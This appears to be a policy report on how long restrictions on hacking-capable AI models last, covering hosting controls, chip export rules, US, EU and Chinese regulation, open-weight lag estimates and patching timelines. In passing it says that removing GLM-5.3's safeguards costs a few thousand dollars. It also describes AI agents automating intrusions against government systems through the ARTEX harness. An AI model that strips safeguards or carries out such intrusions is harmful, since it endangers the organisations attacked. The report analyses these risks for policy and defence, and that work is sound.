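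The minimum length matters because a buyer can order a gene in pieces and join them. Seven pieces of about 150 letters make a gene of 1,000. A company that checks only orders of 200 letters or more would miss all seven, while one that checks from 50 letters could catch them. Buyers can also disguise sequences. In 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the order. A laboratory with enough money can avoid the companies by buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

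Screening is still worth having. The burden on honest customers is small, mostly delay and paperwork, and anyone who evades it still has to do difficult laboratory work. Its main weakness is that a buyer needs only one company that doesn't screen, so requiring every company to screen would help more than improving screening at the companies that already do it.

Hacking has no such supplier. An agent that attacks a network uses a compiler to build programs, a scanner to find machines that respond on the network, and perhaps a tool for analyzing programs without their source code. All of these run on the user's own computer, and defenders use them every day too. The US National Security Agency has given away Ghidra, one of the best-known analysis tools, since 2019. Nobody checks who downloads it, and a rule requiring checks would come too late because copies are already widespread.

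The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's Select Committee on China, describes how someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source tool for AI-run security tests, developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download the tool, and DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so no supplier could have permanently denied the attacker access to either.

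A hacker's attack still has to pass through the victim's login page, network and monitoring, so the victim is a control point, like a DNA company in biology. Services in between, such as code-hosting sites and email providers, can also block an agent, but its user can usually switch to another service.

### What hosting companies can see and refuse

Few people own the machines needed to run a large open-weight model, so most depend on at least one company. That company's options depend on its role.

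| Company | What it can log | What it can refuse | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository, such as Hugging Face | Accounts and downloads, but not later use | It can ask for contact details before a download, or remove the files | Get the files from another site or another user |
| Host that runs the model for customers | Prompts, outputs and payments, unless it has promised not to keep them | Single requests or whole accounts | Try another host, or rent machines |
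| Cloud company that rents out machines | The customer's identity and payments, the number of chips and the amount of network traffic, but usually not prompts | The customer, or continued use of the machines | Try another cloud company, or buy machines |

A host that runs the model has the most control, much like the provider of a closed model. But hosts compete, and some attract customers by promising not to store anything. That promise also helps honest users, such as a company testing its own unreleased software.

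A repository loses most of its control over a model after the first download. The House committees point out that someone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Even ordinary commercial use is hard to trace. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, so their use leaves no trace in any developer's accounts. A small criminal group can use the models in the same way.

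Hosting controls are therefore most useful against people who take the easiest route. They may stop many amateurs and some careless professionals, but a capable user can rent plain machines and run the model on them, as long as the model doesn't need too many.

### The hardware for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 11.2 trillion bits, and since a byte is 8 bits, that is 1.4 terabytes. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

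1,400 gigabytes / 80 gigabytes = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

This is a minimum. The files that Moonshot published take up 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some weights use more than 4 bits, so storing them takes 20 chips. The model also needs memory for the conversations it is working on. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so a practical set-up would be three servers with 24 chips in total. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $72 an hour. With newer chips, one server is enough. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the whole model with room to spare.

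Kimi K3's design lowers the computation per token but not the memory needed, because the next token may require any of the experts. The design also makes it possible to run the model slowly without any AI chips, on a server with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory to hold the weights. K3 uses 50 billion weights for each token, which take up about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server that can read 500 gigabytes a second from memory could therefore produce at most 20 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens would take about 14 hours, which is too slow for a busy service but may be fast enough for an attacker who can wait.

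Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single consumer graphics card could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. The small models Epoch AI compared had up to 40 billion weights, which take up at most 20 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

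Epoch AI has since published newer estimates of the overall lag and the hacking lag, but not of the consumer-hardware lag. The nearest thing to an update is Mozilla's September 2026 report, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the top score was about 60 that summer. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one. The gap was 10 points for the best open-weight model that fits on one server and 23 points for the best that fits on one graphics processor. These figures can't confirm or refute "within a year", because they are score gaps on a single date, but they show that people without a server give up much of what open-weight models can do.

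None of these figures covers hacking. Small models may do worse at hacking than on question-and-answer benchmarks, because long attacks are hard even for the largest open-weight models.

Costs also fall over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, found that the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of benchmark fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, an attack like those Kimi K3.1 Pro completed for about $42 each in AISI's tests would cost $4 to $8 a year later. Prices can also rise. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, the first increase in an open-weight model's list price. Still, the cost of hardware will probably do less each year to keep a capability away from attackers.

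### Chip controls work on training, not on use

The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the training of Chinese models, but Chinese companies had been able to rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, by the law firm Wiley, says that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the June order against Anthropic seemed to assume the opposite.

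On 16 November 2026, BIS closed much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provision. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo. To get a chip's total processing performance, multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

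1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 18 chips needed to hold Kimi K3's weights add up to about 2.4% of the threshold, so a Chinese company could rent enough H100s in one data centre to run 42 copies of the model without triggering the rule. BIS says the rule is meant to stop such companies from using American chips to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

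Even for training, 760 chips are of some use. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as the H100, which would take 760 of them about five months. The best models of 2026 need far more computing power. The threshold applies to each data centre, or to several linked to work as one. A developer might also stay below it by renting fewer chips at each of several separate sites, although splitting a training run between distant sites is difficult.

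The case for the rule is that it raises the cost of training the next strong open-weight model. If the rule halved the computing power available to Chinese developers, the simple formula for the lag would put them a little over nine months behind rather than six. Nobody knows whether the effect will be that large. Parties to existing arrangements have 90 days to get a licence, and models already in training may not be affected at all.

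The rule also burdens people unconnected to China's AI developers. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, and exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences unless the buyer has an American parent. It is also hard to enforce. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

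Other American rules, by contrast, make it easier to sell chips to China. Since January 2026, the government has considered applications to sell China some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Applicants have to list remote users in China and several other countries, and BIS requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised ones. The government therefore gets some information about who uses the chips, but Chinese developers also get more of them.

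The November rule formally removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. The change does not affect open-weight models, because the category never covered published weights.

### The US testing framework and its exemption

An executive order in June 2026 called for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. In August, the White House showed companies the resulting framework but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and logs who uses it. The tests of hacking ability are classified.

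The framework excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. Axios describes the exemption as covering open models in general, not only American ones.

There is a reasonable argument for exempting open models from the White House vetting plan. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that open models don't yet match the best American closed ones. If the government has already tested a closed model with the same ability, it has some idea of what an open-weight model will be able to do a few months later. Testing also takes time and money from small developers. And a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish the strongest open-weight models.

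But the exemption applies to the models that most need testing before release, because their developers can't fix or withdraw them afterwards. Testing an equally capable closed model is only a partial substitute, since the open-weight model might not refuse any requests. A 30-day review would be longer than the two weeks Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights.

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them later. Critics quoted in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) worried that unpredictable limits on American models could drive businesses and governments to Chinese ones. The review's secrecy adds to that problem, because customers can't find out which tests a model passed or compare two models.

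### The debate over restricting Chinese models

By mid-October 2026, the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor blacklisted more of their developers over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), though it had considered both. In June, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July, officials were considering security warnings and limits on government purchases as alternatives to a ban (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). The government was still considering a ban in late August, despite objections from Nvidia and other companies (Hess 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).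 Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

Blacklisting would probably have done little to stop people from using the weights, because the Entity List mainly restricts what others may send to a listed company, and downloading a published file sends the company nothing. The House committees note that Z.ai is already on the list, and anyone can still download GLM-5.3.

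Congress is working on narrower limits. A bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and software built on them, with exceptions that include security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon do the same for models from ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It also covers models that others derive from these through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Neither had become law by mid-October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another approach, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

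The House committees make the strongest public case for acting. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They also worry that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. These concerns give a bank or a ministry reason to be careful about which model it installs, but they don't suggest that a ban would reduce hacking, because an attacker willing to break into a bank won't obey a ban on the model.

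Honest users would bear most of the burden of a ban. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, though most of the others would be easier to replace. The committees concede that American developers don't yet offer an open-weight model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. Defenders would also lose tools unless the law exempted them. A ban would take little revenue from the Chinese developers, since companies like Airbnb and DoorDash pay them nothing.

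Supporting American open-weight models would address the worry about dependence on China, but it would not restrict hacking. It could also shorten open-weight models' lag behind the leading developers if the American models were strong enough.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Among these regimes, only the EU's puts binding safety duties on the developers of the strongest open-weight models. The AI Act exempts most open-source models from much of the paperwork it requires for general-purpose models, but this exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level.

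The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Next Web reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

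A rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses an estimated 50 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold at about 33 trillion training tokens. Moonshot didn't disclose the number of training tokens at launch, so outsiders can't tell whether the presumption applies. Using few weights per token helps a developer make a more capable model while staying below the threshold, which makes the Commission's power to designate models more important than the threshold.

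Moonshot may not get the open-source exemption anyway. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence, and Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement.

The Act's main advantage is that developers must assess and reduce risks before they put a model on the European market. It also covers foreign developers. But some of its duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. A developer can hardly report incidents it has no way of seeing, and protecting weights against theft is pointless once they have been published. The Commission can order a model off the market, but it can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

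The Act also imposes few duties on the person who removes the safeguards. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The House committees estimate that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, far less than a third of that computation would cost. Such a person may be breaking other laws, but those laws apply whichever model they use.

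European rules would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with few assets or customers in Europe. The developer could ignore a fine, or block downloads from Europe and leave users there to get the files elsewhere. Enforcement is a more serious threat to Amazon, Alibaba and Mistral, which do business in Europe.

### China's draft export controls

China has the most direct power over releases, because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences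 for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft therefore regulates nearly the opposite of what the American testing framework covers. It leaves hosted access alone and gives the government a say before certain models leave the country. That is the better place to intervene to restrict hacking, because an official could ask for a worst-case test or a longer delay while the weights are still private. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims.

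Officials might not use the power this way. The ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable, and the Chinese government wants its open-weight models to spread. A simplified licence could be a formality. Officials could also use the power for commercial ends, such as keeping the best models from foreign competitors, without having to explain their reason. Defenders outside China would then lose access to strong models they can run privately.

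Refusing licences could still lengthen the lag considerably, at least until another developer caught up. In Raschka's comparison of 3 December, the best open-weight model from outside China was Amazon's Ergo, and Beijing has no authority over its successors.

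## Estimating how long a restriction lasts and what it is worth

A restriction on hacking stops working once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. AISI calls the time until then "preparation time" because defenders can use it to get ready. A restriction's value depends on how long this time lasts and what defenders do with it.

### From a capability to a date

The estimate takes six steps:

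1. Name the capability. "Hacking" is too broad. A usable description gives a task and a success rate, such as completing a particular simulated attack in at least half of all attempts.
2. Find the date on which a closed model with that capability first became available, even if only to selected partners.
3. Add the lag for that capability, taken from tests of the same skill. For hacking, AISI's July estimate was four to seven months.
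4. Adjust for delayed weights, but only if the lag ends on the day a model was announced or went live on its developer's own service. If the lag already runs to the publication of the weights, adding the delay counts it twice.
5. Adjust for cost. If only a large company could afford to run the open-weight model, most attackers will have to wait longer.
6. Ask what defenders can finish by the resulting date.

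The result is the date when the restriction stops working against everyone. The restriction can fail earlier against particular people, such as someone who steals an approved account or finds a way around the filters.

### The hacking ability of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up between 7 August and 7 November. This forecast could easily have failed, because AISI had measured the lag on older models and warned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

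They did repeat it, and roughly on schedule. The exact date depends on how one names the capability in the first step.

| Level of hacking ability | Open-weight model that reached it | Weights public | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes AISI's 32-step attack once in ten runs | Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | 111 |
| Builds complete attacks on its own | GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 143 |
| Matches Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 |

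Kimi K3's one success is too weak to count as a match. UK AISI / CAISI concluded from it that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a foothold, but it never ran its own code on a target in ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete any task in the company's set of long attacks. Closed models began to complete some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later did too, though less reliably than the best closed models. An unreliable model still helps an attacker who has many targets. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one break-in, although each failure may alert a victim.

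GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 came within three points of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but it scored five points lower on Epoch AI's broader hacking index. It had probably caught up in turning known flaws into attacks, but not in hacking as a whole.

Kimi K3.1 Pro provides stronger evidence because it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and which is presumably at least as good at hacking as the April model. The ability that Anthropic restricted in April therefore stayed out of open-weight models for between 143 and 211 days, or about five to seven months. This is one successful forecast, and open-weight models could take more or less time to match the next jump.

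Cost makes little difference to the date for an attacker who can afford to rent the machines. For someone limited to a single consumer graphics card, the date would be between October 2026 and April 2027 if Epoch AI's general lag of six to twelve months applies, and probably later for long attacks.

### Release dates and test dates

The same two models can give quite different lags. Counted from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June:

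| Event | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service | 23 October | 136 days |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | 4 November | 148 days |
| AISI publishes its comparison | 8 December | 182 days |

The restriction ended on 4 November, when the weights became public. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for hacking extends past that date, as does the period in the last row.

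The test date also matters because official results can appear weeks after a model's weights are published. AISI describes the gap as advance notice of when a capability will be available without a closed developer's protections, but its own confirmation came 34 days after Moonshot published the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, 20 days after that model's weights. An organisation that waits for an official test before acting loses part of its preparation time and is then exposed for some weeks.

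The same procedure can be applied to the next restriction. GPT-6 Astra has completed AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, and Epoch AI was already scoring the model in October. If the lag is still four to seven months, an open-weight model should match Astra between February and May 2027, or a little sooner, since OpenAI may have released Astra before October. According to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, also expects models as good as today's closed ones to be downloadable in 2027.

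### What defenders can finish in that time

Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Someone then has to check each flaw, write a fix, publish it and get users to install it.

Software makers have sped up the first part of this work. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that big providers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency has also told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*).

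Installing fixes is slower. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covered flaws that the US government had listed as known to be used by attackers. Once a fix was available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of them, and about 8% were still open after a year. These figures predate the models discussed here, but much of the delay comes from testing updates and scheduling downtime, which a better model doesn't automatically shorten.

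Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw 30 days after Mythos Preview appeared, and the software's maker needed another 60 days to publish a fix. If an open-weight model caught up after four months, users would have had 32 days to install the fix. At the pace Verizon measured, most of them would still have been vulnerable. If it caught up after seven months, they would have had 124 days, and well over half would have been safe. The three-month difference between these forecasts therefore determines whether the typical organisation is protected.

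Ament and colleagues found that an open-weight model can turn a public fix into a working attack before users receive the update. Software makers can therefore gain more from shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it than from finding another thousand flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet.

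Some preparation doesn't depend on knowing the flaws. An organisation can list every system that outsiders can reach, move its administration pages onto a private network, and set stolen passwords to be revoked automatically. Much of that can be done in four to seven months, and it helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

Other repairs, such as replacing encryption, take far longer than any likely lag. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption, following a public warning that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. The NCSC's timetable for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, which it set before these discoveries, runs to 2035, so a restriction lasting a few months would cover only the start of a similar replacement.

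### Using the delay to adapt

Some researchers argue that this preparation is the main reason to restrict anything. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that restricting a capability gets harder as more developers become able to build it. They therefore want society to do more to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, through measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, if a criminal wants to extort money from a clinic by locking its files, the police might deter him, network security might keep him out, and good backups would let the clinic restore its files without paying.

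Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher, makes a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that keeping a capability scarce indefinitely would take ever more intrusive control over computers and software, because reaching any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the buffer to adapt.

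Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the premise, because an ability that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in the spring was free to download by November. A delay alone is worth little for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 clinics have the same unpatched flaw, and attackers would break into a tenth of the vulnerable ones as soon as they had a capable model. A five-month restriction that nobody uses to prepare postpones 100 break-ins by five months. If 900 clinics install a fix in the meantime, 90 of those break-ins never happen.

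The main weakness of adaptation is how long patching can take. Adaptation works well for software that updates itself, such as a browser, provided that its maker delivers fixes as soon as it publishes them. It works badly for a clinic with old equipment and no security staff, which may not install a fix within seven months, or even seventeen. Bernardi and colleagues' third category matters more for such places, because backups help whichever flaw the attacker used. A developer that justifies a restriction by the time it gives defenders should be able to name who is using that time. Glasswing had about 200 partners by the summer, a small share of the organisations at risk.

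### Marginal risk

Restrictions also have downsides, so it matters how much harm they prevent. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they enable beyond what people could already cause with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. They wrote that an assessment should name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence that open models increase the risk, and consider how hard the added risk is to defend against. They found that most studies of the time had skipped some of these steps.

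Open-weight models may add less risk than they seem to when used to find flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that, even without models like Mythos, researchers could already find many of the bugs it found. Aisle, a security company, claimed that its own AI agents had beaten Mythos in several tests. Neither shows that an ordinary criminal could have done the same.

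Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objects to looking at one skill at a time. He argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a private agent that helps a little with many tasks could change that economy a great deal. He imagines a person managing a team of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. On this view, a model can add a lot of risk even if a skilled hacker can already do everything it can.

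Price matters in the same way. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 20 hours a human expert would need for AISI's older 32-step attack would cost $2,000, compared with about $42 for a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newer ranges. These are different networks without active defenders, so the ratio doesn't measure how much cheaper attacks have become. But if attacks become even ten times cheaper, criminals can target victims who weren't worth attacking before.

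Because organisations patch slowly, the increase in the number of flaws attackers exploit matters more than the increase in their speed. In Verizon's data, organisations did little patching in the first month after a fix came out. An attacker who needed a month to turn a fix into an attack would have found most targets unpatched, and one who needs a day finds only somewhat more. Previously, attackers could ignore most published flaws because exploiting each one took skilled work, and organisations that were slow to patch benefited without noticing.

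The answer also depends on which model is used as the baseline. On Moonshot's hacking test, the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which was already downloadable, so the release added almost nothing by that comparison. But it added a great deal compared with Kimi K3, from July. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows quickly. A developer deciding whether to publish can reasonably use the current baseline, since it can't recall other people's models, but a government that wants to know what open weights have added overall needs an older one.

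### Attacks reported in autumn 2026

Real attacks are the best evidence of marginal risk, and official reports of them became more common late in the year. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency attributed their lower cost largely to the wide availability of hacking harnesses "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission.

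On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had used AI since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order told agencies to use that term. The notice describes agents that quickly try many ways into a system, adjust failed requests within moments, and log in with passwords they have just discovered. They often combine several small configuration mistakes to take control of a system. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

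Both agencies singled out ARTEX, an open-source harness for security testing. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) says ARTEX came out in July and attackers were misusing it by August. The code-hosting site GitHub removed it on 8 October. A count of ARTEX control pages left visible on the internet found 8,427 between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the count shows that taking down a tool does little once people have copied it.

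These reports show that attackers use AI agents against real organisations, but not how many of the attacks depended on open-weight models. The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together and gives no share for either. The FBI notice describes harnesses and behaviour but doesn't name any models or give the number of incidents. The timing is also inconclusive. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, just before the rise began, but ARTEX had come out a few weeks earlier, and its use with older models could explain the same rise. Some of the increase may also come from victims now knowing what to look for.

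Investigators could learn more about how attackers get access to models. A harness has to store the address it sends requests to, so a seized server may show whether the attacker used a reseller, a hosting company or a model on their own machine. Closed developers could search their logs for the commands used in a known attack. Publishing even a rough share of attacks for each kind of access, based on a sample of such cases, would help more in estimating the value of restrictions than another count of incidents.

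The reports also give little evidence about Mythos-level ability. The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Weaker models than Kimi K3.1 Pro could probably have carried out many of these attacks, so restricting the strongest models would have done little to stop them. In early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. If criminals start using large numbers of previously unknown flaws in 2027, that would be much clearer evidence that the spread of this ability does harm.

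For now the attackers' tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. The NCSC warned that this could change if the makers of later tools put more effort into stealth.

### Whether open weights help defenders more

Defenders use open-weight models too, and supporters of these models think this outweighs the misuse. Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had defended itself with GLM-5.2, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". According to The Next Web, he argues that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a criminal gang can.

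Z.ai takes Delangue's side. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued at the launch of GLM-5.3 that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed developers. It reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). But Z.ai had not yet released the weights when it announced those results, so they are a good reason to give defenders access to a strong model but a weaker reason to let everyone download it.

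Delangue is right that some defensive work spreads easily. If a volunteer uses an open-weight model to find and fix a flaw in a popular library, everyone who installs the new version is safer. The same goes for a rule that recognises ARTEX's traffic.

Papadatos is right about the rest of the work. Each hospital has to install the fix itself, and Verizon's figure of 55 days is much longer than a week. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because defensive systems that act on their own aren't yet reliable enough.

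Giving defenders the model first would resolve much of the disagreement. Z.ai accepted this principle when it gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, as Axios reported, but two weeks was too short to get many fixes installed. An open-weight developer that wanted to partly address Papadatos's objection could give volunteers and small teams hosted access for two or three months before publishing the weights, though everyone else would have to wait.
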